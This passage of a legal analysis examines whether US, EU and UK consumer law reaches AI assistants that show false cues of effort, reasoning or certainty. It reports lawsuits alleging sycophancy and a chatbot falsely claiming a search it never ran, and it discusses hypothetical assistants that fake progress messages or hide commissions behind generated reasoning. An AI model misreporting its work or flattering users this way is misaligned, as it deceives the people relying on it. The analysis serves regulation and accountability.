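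In 2019, Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million to settle FTC allegations that it had falsely claimed a program had detected malware symptoms. Support.com, which supplied the program and did repairs remotely, agreed to pay another $10 million to settle allegations that it had supplied the means to deceive. The FTC planned to use the money for refunds. The charge against Support.com matters for AI assistants because a business often puts its own name on a chatbot that another company built.

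The scan was a false effort cue because it implied that an inspection had produced the diagnosis. But the FTC's charge concerned the diagnosis itself. In the insurance example, "Comparing 214 plans" is false even if the recommended plan is a good one. The precedent would fit better if the assistant said its comparison had found this plan to be the cheapest, when a sales commission had already determined the choice. The companies settled, so no judge had to rule on the FTC's theory.

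The FTC also had more leverage to obtain refunds in 2019, when it filed this case directly in federal court. Two years later, the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision limited its power to win refunds there. Companies can still agree to refunds in a settlement, but they now have less reason to.

### Credit Karma's odds of approval

Credit Karma shows people their credit scores and recommends products such as credit cards. According to the FTC (2022), the company falsely told many users from February 2018 to April 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for a card or had "90% odds" of getting it. For many of the "pre-approved" offers, lenders rejected almost a third of the people who applied. Applying took time and triggered a credit check, which could lower the applicant's score.

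These labels acted as certainty cues and failed the calibration test. An accurate label for some of the cards would have been closer to "about two in three applicants get this". The FTC later quoted a Credit Karma employee who made much the same point: "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that."

The best evidence came from Credit Karma's own A/B tests, which show different versions of a screen to different users. People were more likely to click on an offer labeled "preapproved" than on one that gave them "excellent" odds. The FTC cited these tests as proof that the company knew it was conveying false certainty. The tests also help to show materiality, because the wording changed what people did. Park and colleagues' study of confident AI wording has no equivalent result. If a company tested "I am certain" against "I think" on its own customers, it would produce the evidence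 that academic researchers lack.

Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million and to stop misrepresenting people's odds of approval for credit. It must also keep records of its user research, including A/B tests, surveys and eye-tracking studies, so investigators can find out why it chose a design. The FTC called the misrepresentation a dark pattern but charged it as ordinary deception.

Credit Karma predicted lenders' decisions, and applicants learned whether the prediction was right when the lender replied. Someone who buys an insurance plan because an assistant said "I am certain" may never find out whether another plan would have been better. This difference could matter in a case about an assistant.

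### Claims about AI accuracy

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool was around 53% accurate in tests on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance. The developers of the underlying model had trained or fine-tuned it to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

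The FTC argued that Workado's 98% claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it at the time. The agency approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order requires no payment, but it prohibits Workado from making any claim about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. That wording isn't limited to advertisements, so it could arguably cover a percentage that the tool displays beside a result.

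DoNotPay advertised its subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's nor hired lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order lets it compare the service to a real lawyer only if it has enough evidence. The case concerned the chatbot's claim to a lawyer's authority as much as its accuracy, and it resembles the "Simulated Authority" pattern on one of the academic lists.

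Texas used its own consumer law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' conditions and treatment for staff in at least four major Texas hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, and the Texas Attorney General alleged that this and other accuracy claims were deceptive. The state considered the figure "likely inaccurate", as Singer, Hutnik and colleagues report in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (2024). Pieces settled in September 2024, accepting restrictions on its future marketing but paying nothing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

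A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that the company's system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a doctor reviews those. This seems a sensible way to catch mistakes, but if the company calculated its error rate this way, the figure would omit every hallucination the second AI missed. Pieces also said it had signed the agreement in good faith and supported more oversight of clinical AI.

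All three companies made these claims to attract customers. An advertisement is usually the same for everyone, so investigators can compare one sentence with one set of tests. A cue inside a conversation appears after the user has chosen the product, can change with every question, and may come from the model rather than a copywriter. The two older software cases are closer to AI assistants in one respect than the AI cases are, because PC Health Check's diagnosis and Credit Karma's odds both appeared on the screen while people were using the service.

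The accuracy cases still indicate what evidence a company would need to justify a confidence label. Workado's problem was partly that good performance on academic writing was weak evidence of good performance on marketing copy. By the same reasoning, an insurance assistant that displays "95% confident" should have test results for insurance recommendations, and a high score on general-knowledge questions wouldn't be enough.

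### FTC guidance and federal policy

FTC staff guidance comes closer to this subject than the agency's AI cases do. In "The Luring Test", a May 2023 post for businesses, staff attorney Michael Atleson warned that people may trust chatbots too readily because they seem human or impartial, and that companies could exploit this trust to steer people into harmful decisions. A second post, "Succor Borne Every Minute", advised companies in June 2024 not to misrepresent what their AI companions are or can do, and not to use people's attachment to a chatbot to sell them things.

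WIRED reported in March 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission had removed "The Luring Test" from its website, along with hundreds of other posts from the previous administration. The posts never had legal force, so removing them doesn't make any practice legal, although it may suggest that the agency has other priorities.

In *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America and its allies also asked the FTC and every state attorney general to investigate AI characters that pose as mental-health professionals. Three months later, in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which lets it compel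 companies to answer without accusing them of breaking the law.

Federal policy has since moved toward fewer restrictions on AI. In December 2025, the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC had charged Rytr partly with supplying the means to deceive, the theory it used against Support.com. That theory may still apply to false cues, because Rytr's customers could use its tool honestly, whereas PC Health Check was set up to give false results. The Workado order shows that the current administration still enforces the ban on deception against AI companies.

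The same month, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy addresses that question. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and courts would decide whether the FTC's interpretation is right.

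Even if courts accepted the argument, it would probably not protect false cues. A state that required a company to replace "Comparing 214 plans" with "Checked 6 plans" would be making the display more truthful. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

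### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to do more about delusional outputs and sycophancy. A month later, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when its attorney general sued Character Technologies and the company's two founders, as Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports. The company's product, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented or familiar characters and has more than 20 million monthly users.

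Most of the claims in Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI use the state's general consumer protection law, according to JD Supra's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. The state alleges that the company's chatbots imitate humans, that their filters let through sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and that the company doesn't disclose the risks. The Record reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order against what it calls "dangerous technology". Character.AI has banned minors from its chatbots.

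These allegations are mainly about chatbots posing as people and harming children, not about false signs of work.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Four of the ten counts fall under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida can therefore seek penalties without an earlier order against the company.

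In its deception count, Florida alleges five false claims or omissions. Four concern OpenAI's assurances about safety, testing and what ChatGPT can do, or its failure to warn of dangers. The other is that ChatGPT falsely appears to have human characteristics through "first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". Florida is thus treating a chatbot's wording as a deceptive representation by its maker. A case over a chatbot saying "I am certain" would have to do the same.

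First-person pronouns are a difficult place to start, because most adults presumably know that ChatGPT is software and investigators can't use server logs to check whether the word "I" is deceptive. Florida responds that people who know they are talking to a machine may still believe it is aware.

The complaint mentions confident wording only as background. One passage criticizes ChatGPT for giving wrong tax advice while "confidently conveying" that the user did not need an accountant. Another describes Allan Brooks, who came to believe during weeks of conversation that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. When Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was only role-playing, it replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". It also told him that his theory could help find aliens in radio signals from space, and that it had already done so.

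Brooks bought a subscription after ChatGPT told him he would need one to develop the theory. The story therefore includes a false assurance of certainty, a claim about a search that never took place, and a purchase. That is most of what a deception case about false cues would need, although the complaint doesn't establish that the assurance or the claim came before the purchase. Florida instead uses the story to argue that OpenAI profits from a chatbot that agrees with users and keeps them talking.

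The complaint is 83 pages long and doesn't mention typing indicators, response delays or displayed reasoning.

### The other suits against OpenAI

Later in June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was jointly investigating OpenAI. New York and California lead the investigation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*, and New York has subpoenaed documents on subjects including advertising, user engagement and retention. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

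On October 14, Arizona and seven other states sued OpenAI in their own courts. The other seven were West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho and Arkansas, which all have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), as do Florida and Kentucky. The administration's campaign against state AI laws has therefore not stopped officials of its own party from using general consumer law.

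Eight US states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT prompts teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and stay longer.

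That last allegation overlaps with false certainty. If an assistant agrees with users whether or not they are right, its agreement is poor evidence that they are, and they may not realize this. A court that accepted the argument would make it easier to challenge unfounded confidence in general. But the states would probably rely on the content of harmful conversations, and could win without showing that any phrase misstated ChatGPT's reliability.

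OpenAI replied that it has built safety protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It wants states to adopt policies for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. OpenAI addressed the allegations about children more directly than those about deceiving adults.

### What the courts have yet to decide

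The most relevant ruling so far came in a private lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage son, who had used Character.AI heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including one under the same state statute that Florida now uses against OpenAI. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

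OpenAI or another company could raise the free-speech defense again if a state challenged a phrase such as "I am certain". The defense would be much weaker for an invented progress message, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

The main open question about effort cues is whether a false account of the work is enough for liability when the answer itself is sound. Office Depot's customers got a false diagnosis as well as a meaningless scan, so the FTC didn't have to consider the scan on its own. For deliberation cues, a court would first have to decide what an ordinary user takes a "Thinking" panel to mean, and none of the FTC settlements helps with that.

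Someone would also have to discover staged effort before anyone could bring a case about it. Office Depot's employees could see that the program gave the same result on healthy computers, and anyone could have tested it by running it on a new computer. An assistant's users have no comparable test. Evidence would most likely come from an employee or a subpoena. New York's request for documents on engagement and retention might turn up tests of delays or confident wording, if OpenAI has run any.

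## Would European consumer law reach them?

European consumer law already covers many false cues. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false or deceptive statements that are likely to change a consumer's decision, and the UK has a similar law with heavier fines. A false "Comparing 214 plans" message would probably break both. As in the United States, a silent pause would be the hardest cue to challenge. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would add a general ban on deceptive interfaces. Its new blacklist mostly covers familiar sales tricks, such as false claims of low stock.

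### How the directive works

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, even from abroad, and covers conduct before, during and after a sale. As a directive, it sets out what national laws must achieve, so each of the 27 member states enforces its own version. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a "general safety net".

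A practice can be unfair under any of five provisions:

1. Annex I is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end.
2. Article 6 prohibits misleading actions. A business breaks it by giving false information, or by presenting true information deceptively, about one of the subjects the article lists. These include the product's main characteristics, its price and the nature of the sales process.
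3. Article 7 prohibits misleading omissions, such as hiding a fact that people need for an informed decision or concealing a commercial motive.
4. Articles 8 and 9 prohibit aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to limit people's freedom of choice.
5. Article 5 contains a general clause for everything else. It applies if a business falls short of "professional diligence", roughly the skill and care of an honest business in its field, and materially distorts consumers' behavior.

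A practice that isn't on the blacklist must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a transactional decision she would not otherwise have made. A transactional decision is one about whether or how to buy, pay for or keep a product, including a decision not to act. The EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a customer had gone to a shop for a discounted laptop that turned out to be unavailable, and the court held that entering a shop can be a transactional decision. Clicking through from an assistant to an insurer's website would presumably count too.

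EU consumer law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Judges can decide without a survey how such a person would react. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about a lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice said that the definition allows for the possibility that cognitive biases affect the consumer's decisions. A company therefore couldn't defeat a claim about a fake search animation simply by arguing that a rational customer would ignore it.

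If a practice is likely to affect mainly a vulnerable group, and the business could have foreseen this, courts assess it from the perspective of the average member of that group instead. The directive mentions people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity.

### The insurance assistant under the directive

The directive applies only to commercial practices, meaning conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. All four cues in the insurance example appear beside a recommendation that earns the assistant's maker a commission, so they are commercial practices. They contain no false information about the plan, but Article 6 also covers false information about the comparison service and how the sale came about.

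| Cue | What it misstates, in Article 6's terms | Weakest part of the case |
|---|---|---|
| A nine-second wait | How the company performs the service | Whether a silent pause implies anything |
| "Comparing 214 plans" | The nature of the sales process | Whether the number changed a decision |
| Reasoning generated after the choice | The motives for the recommendation | Whether readers take it as a record of the choice |
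| "I am certain" | The results to expect from the assistant | Whether customers discount the phrase |

"Comparing 214 plans" is again the easiest case, because the statement is false and concerns the main thing a comparison service does. The company could cite Buell and Norton to argue that the number made no difference. This defense might work slightly better in Europe than in the United States, where the FTC presumes that express claims are material. But European law defines a transactional decision broadly, which helps the case against the company. If a user goes straight to the insurer but would have tried another comparison site after reading "Checked 6 plans", the false number has changed her decision.

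The directive also exempts puffery, and the company might argue that "I am certain" counts. That argument is weak when the assistant is answering a direct question about which plan to buy, and weaker still for a claim like "95% confident".

As in the United States, the case against the reasoning is strongest if the reasoning leaves out a commission that influenced the choice. That would probably be a misleading omission under Article 7. One blacklist entry may also apply. It bans showing search results without clearly disclosing that a business paid for a higher ranking. If an insurer paid extra to be the assistant's first choice, an authority could argue that the recommendation is a search result with undisclosed paid ranking. A commission at the same rate for every plan probably wouldn't count as payment for a higher ranking.

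Another entry bans giving materially inaccurate information about market conditions in order to sell something on worse terms than usual. A false market-wide comparison that promotes an overpriced plan might fall under this ban, but the authority would have to prove that the company intended to sell on those terms, so Article 6 would usually be simpler to use.

The case against the pause is weaker in the EU than in the United States. In Tan and colleagues' study, 18% of participants took a delay as a sign of thought. The FTC might consider them a significant minority, but the EU test is about the average consumer. An authority would again do better to challenge the pause and the progress message together.

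The rules on aggressive practices add little. Undue influence involves using a position of power to pressure someone, and a false progress message reassures the user more than it pressures her. The rules might apply if an assistant told a frightened patient it was certain she would lose her chance to get insurance unless she bought a plan that night.

The general clause could cover displays that harm people without deceiving them, as the American unfairness test does. A company could fall short of professional diligence if it knew that its accurate reasoning panel was leading customers to buy unsuitable plans and left the panel unchanged.

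Insurance sellers have further duties under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, which also covers many comparison websites. A seller that claims to give advice based on a fair and personal analysis must examine a sufficiently large number of contracts. Checking 6 of 214 plans could therefore break insurance law even if the progress message were accurate. The seller must also tell customers whether it earns a commission.

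### Honest mistakes and missing evidence

A false claim can be a misleading action even if the business took proper care. The Court of Justice held this in *CHS Tour Services* (2013), where an Austrian travel company had advertised exclusive rights to certain hotels. The company had checked this with the hotels and secured contracts, but they let another company book rooms anyway. An assistant's maker therefore couldn't escape Article 6 by showing that it tested the model thoroughly and never expected it to write "I am certain".

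European consumer law can also apply to a single conversation. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that one false statement to one person can be a commercial practice, even if the company didn't intend to mislead. A company therefore can't argue, as it can in the United States, that one strange output is not a practice. Proving that a certainty cue is false is still a problem, since one wrong answer is little evidence of poor calibration.

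Under Article 12 of the directive, national authorities and courts must have the power to demand proof of a factual claim and to treat the claim as false if the business doesn't provide it. An authority could ask how many plans the system checked, or what testing supports "95% confident". But it would need some reason to ask, and outsiders have little reason to suspect that a search message is invented.

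National laws must also give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

### Why the Digital Services Act adds little

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, looks at first like a better fit. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, even when no purchase is involved.

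Article 25 of the Digital Services Act binds only online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. That covers social networks and marketplaces, but generally not an assistant that answers one person in a private chat. Article 25 wouldn't apply to an assistant classed as a search engine either, because the act treats search engines as a separate category and the article doesn't mention them.

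Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. The exclusion prevents two sets of rules, with different enforcers, from applying to the same conduct, but it also removes most of the cases that matter here. For example, Article 25 does not cover false search messages from a shopping assistant inside an online marketplace. The assistant is part of the platform's interface, but its messages help to sell products, so the directive covers them instead.

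The extent of the exclusion isn't entirely clear, because "covered" could mean every practice within the directive's scope or only those the directive prohibits. On the narrower reading, Article 25 would still apply to a marketplace assistant whose misleading display was unlikely to affect a transactional decision. Article 25 would not reach a stand-alone chatbot on either reading.

### Italy's cases on AI errors

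The most relevant European cases come from Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In June 2025, it began investigating DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the chatbot of the same name. The authority alleged that DeepSeek didn't give users a sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible warning that its AI might produce inaccurate or invented information.

This case is mainly about omission. People who don't know that a chatbot invents facts may choose it over a rival or act on its answers without checking them. The authority thus treated information about an assistant's reliability as something consumers need, even when the assistant is free.

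DeepSeek offered to make its warnings more visible and easier to understand, and to provide them in Italian. The authority made these commitments binding and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. If a company breaks such commitments, the authority can fine it and reopen the case.

In 2026, the authority closed similar cases against Mistral AI, the French company behind the assistant Le Chat, and Scaleup, the Turkish company behind an app called Nova AI. Both companies promised clearer warnings about errors. Scaleup also agreed to explain that Nova AI gives access to several chatbots through one interface and doesn't combine or process their answers. That commitment comes closest to addressing effort cues, because it corrects a possible misunderstanding about how the service produces an answer. A user who thought the app compared several models' answers might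 trust the result too much.

The cases have limited bearing on certainty cues because they concern missing warnings, not the confident wording of particular answers. DeepSeek could comply fully while its chatbot kept saying "I am certain" about answers that are right 70% of the time. The same warning appears below good and bad answers, so users can't use it to tell which kind they are reading.

Still, a company that has accepted such commitments would find it hard to argue later that reliability doesn't matter to its customers. An authority could then ask whether an assistant's confident wording undermines the warning beneath it.

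### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the substance of the existing provisions on misleading and aggressive practices and add a new chapter of rules for digital markets.

Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behavior. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the new ban would apply to every business with an online interface. That would include the makers of stand-alone assistants. EU law has had no general definition of dark patterns until now. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) noted that the only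 official one applied to online platforms.

Article 10 could also reduce what an authority has to prove, because another provision of the proposal would make any breach of the new digital rules unfair in itself. If the provisions are read literally, an authority that showed a "Thinking" panel was likely to deceive people wouldn't also have to show that it was likely to change a transactional decision. This would help most with deliberation cues, because there is little evidence about how they affect decisions. But a company could argue that the word "otherwise" implies that deception counts only when it also distorts economic behavior. Lawmakers could settle this by rewording the sentence.

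It is also unclear whether the ban covers certainty cues. A progress message is clearly part of an interface, whereas "I am certain" appears inside a model's answer. The ban is probably broad enough to cover the phrase, because it applies to how a business operates as well as designs its interface, but a company could argue that the phrase is content. The carried-over rules on misleading actions would apply either way.

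The proposal would also make continuing to use a service a transactional decision (Article 3(3)). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how people already interpret the directive. A false cue could therefore be unlawful because it keeps someone using a free chatbot, even if they never buy anything. An authority would still need evidence that the cue had this effect, and Cox and colleagues found none for their "thinking" panes.

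### The ten blacklisted patterns

The new blacklist would contain 62 practices, ten of them dark patterns, according to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš, 2026), a Czech article on the proposal. The article names three of the ten: creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and suggesting that the highlighted option is the only one. Stanciuc (2026) adds pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) also mentions fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

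The table compares these seven patterns with the false cue that comes closest to each. The examples are invented.

| Blacklisted pattern | Closest false cue | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| False scarcity | A staged search that "finds" only two places left | Effort |
| Pre-ticked extras | None | None |
| Repeated requests to reverse a decision | New "reasoning" each time the user declines | Deliberation |
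| Fake notifications | "Your comparison of 214 plans is ready" | Effort |
| Complicated refusal | An invented "Processing" delay when the user cancels | Effort |
| Refusal presented as the wrong choice | "I am certain you will regret this" | Certainty |
| Highlighted option presented as the only one | "I checked every plan, and only this one suits you" | Effort and certainty |

In most of these examples, the blacklist would ban the pressure or obstruction around the cue, not the cue itself. For instance, an invented delay during cancellation might be illegal because it makes leaving harder, but the same delay before an ordinary answer wouldn't be. The last example fits the blacklist most closely, because the false claim about the search makes the user think she has no alternative.

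None of the seven covers the plain progress message "Comparing 214 plans" or a "Thinking" panel that appears after the system has made its choice. *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to stop fake countdowns. Like the timers on the FTC's list, fake countdowns hurry people but imply nothing about the work behind an answer.

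The Commission could later add or change blacklisted patterns through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. At present, only the EU's legislators can change the list. The Commission could then add an entry for false claims about an assistant's work without reopening the whole act, if it thought one was justified. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and a new outright ban might count as one.

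### AI agents that make contracts

Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a commentary by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that the rules would cover a retailer's own shopping assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

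- The agent asks for confirmation before every contract.
- It asks only for contracts that meet the consumer's criteria, such as those above a price limit.
- It never asks.

Consumers could change this setting at any time. If they choose confirmation, the agent must give them key information, including the price and the seller's identity, before they commit.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, regardless of the setting. Dolejš reports that the lawyer Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, sees the disclosure duty as a way to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

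This would address the most serious problem with the reasoning in the insurance example, but it wouldn't apply to insurance itself, because Article 26 excludes financial services. It also applies only to software that can make contracts, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that just recommends a product. And disclosing a commission doesn't correct the other cues. An agent could truthfully disclose that a hotel is paying it and still claim to have compared 214 hotels after checking 6.

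Article 27 relaxes some information duties where software acts for both buyer and seller. That is sensible for false effort cues, because a progress animation is unlikely to influence another program. But a false claim about what the agent checked could still mislead the person who later reads its report.

### Enforcement and fines

At present, national authorities enforce EU consumer law, and the Commission only coordinates them in large cross-border cases. The Commission wants to investigate some of these cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It needs a regulation for this because it can enforce only rules that apply directly, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A companion proposal would revise the EU's system for cooperation on consumer enforcement.

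For coordinated cross-border cases, national laws would still have to allow maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A single member state can therefore already threaten a large company with a serious fine for a first offense, which the FTC usually can't do.

The new power would matter for AI assistants because a company usually offers the same product across the EU. The Commission could obtain the server records and product tests in one investigation, instead of several national authorities having to request them. But it would have to decide that a false cue justified one of its large cases.

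### Criticisms of the proposal

Sibony and colleagues, four legal scholars, welcome several of the changes but call the act's title a misnomer, since it would also govern sales in physical shops. Their more practical objection is that the Commission could update the blacklist only for digital practices. They want that power to cover the whole list. The limit could matter for false cues because, in the Office Depot case, employees ran the fake scan in a store. If the Commission later blacklisted fake diagnostic scans as an interface pattern, a business might dispute whether the ban applied to a machine on a shop counter.

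Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, supports the blacklist. She argues that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but that the need for complex case-by-case assessments has let such design spread. This is a good argument for clear bans, but it also implies that false cues will remain harder to stop while the blacklist omits them.

Her main complaint is that the act leaves too much work to users. Article 17 would require companies to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Several members of the European Parliament share her criticism. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak,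 who will negotiate the act for the Greens, fears a new version of the cookie banner.

An off switch would be an even worse remedy for false cues than for autoplay. People can't tell that a search message is false, so they have no reason to turn it off, whereas they notice when a video starts automatically and can decide whether they like it.

Domínguez de Olazábal also wants a clearer account of how Article 10 fits with the Digital Services Act and the rest of consumer law, and objects to the proposal's treatment of vulnerable people. The proposal would extend the definition of vulnerability to people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance", but only if it is grave enough to impair their judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds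 to commercial pressure. The new definition might cover someone choosing health insurance soon after a worrying diagnosis, but probably not someone who was merely tired and short of money.

Some groups had asked for broader reforms before the proposal appeared. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, wanted the definition of a commercial practice to cover every design and interaction that consumers encounter online. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the main European consumer organization, called for businesses to prove their compliance with the law once consumers pointed to possible misconduct. That would help with effort cues, because only the company knows what its servers did during a pause, but users would still need to point to some sign of misconduct first.

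The proposals are not yet law. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, will now discuss them. Neither has taken a position, and they may change the text considerably. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act enters into force, so companies must follow the existing directive until at least late 2027.

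### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU in 2020 but kept consumer rules based on the directive. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced them in April 2025. The Act has the same basic structure, with bans on misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, a professional-diligence test, and a blacklist of 32 practices. The blacklist includes fake reviews but not false signs of effort, deliberation or certainty.

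The British ban on misleading actions is a little broader. The EU directive lists the subjects a misleading claim must concern, whereas the UK act covers false information about a product, a business or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision". Under the UK act, an authority would only have to show that "Comparing 214 plans" was relevant to the decision and likely to change it, without deciding whether the claim describes a characteristic of the service or part of the sales process.

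Under the UK act, people can also be vulnerable because of their circumstances. The act doesn't use the proposed EU wording about circumstances grave enough to impair a person's judgment, so a British authority might find it easier to protect the worried insurance buyer.

The larger difference is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken consumer law without first going to court, and can fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission is still asking for a similar power, with a lower maximum fine.

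In 2026, the CMA published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The owner of an insurance website therefore couldn't blame the model's developer if the site's assistant said "I am certain" without good reason. The CMA also tells businesses to be open about using AI, set agents up to comply with consumer law, monitor how they perform and fix problems quickly.

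Monitoring is the most useful part of this advice for certainty cues, because a company that regularly checks its assistant's recommendations can discover that "certain" answers are right only 70% of the time. It would then struggle to argue that leaving the wording unchanged meets the standard of professional diligence.

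## Do laws written for AI and chatbots cover them?

Laws written for AI mostly don't cover false cues. The EU's AI Act bans deceptive techniques, but only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Its disclosure rules, like most US chatbot laws, require companies to tell users they are dealing with a machine. An assistant can comply by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" and still show users a search that never happened. The closest law to a ban on false cues is a California one that prohibits AI from implying it has a health-care license, but it covers only that kind of false authority.

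### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists practices that are illegal whatever the product. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and deception, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and it applies only if all four hold:

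1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

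There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behavior and from the behavior to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this as a fifth condition.

The insurance assistant clearly meets the first condition, and "Comparing 214 plans" probably meets the second. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people, or deceives them even if nobody intended it to, and that influences them in a way that undermines their free choice.

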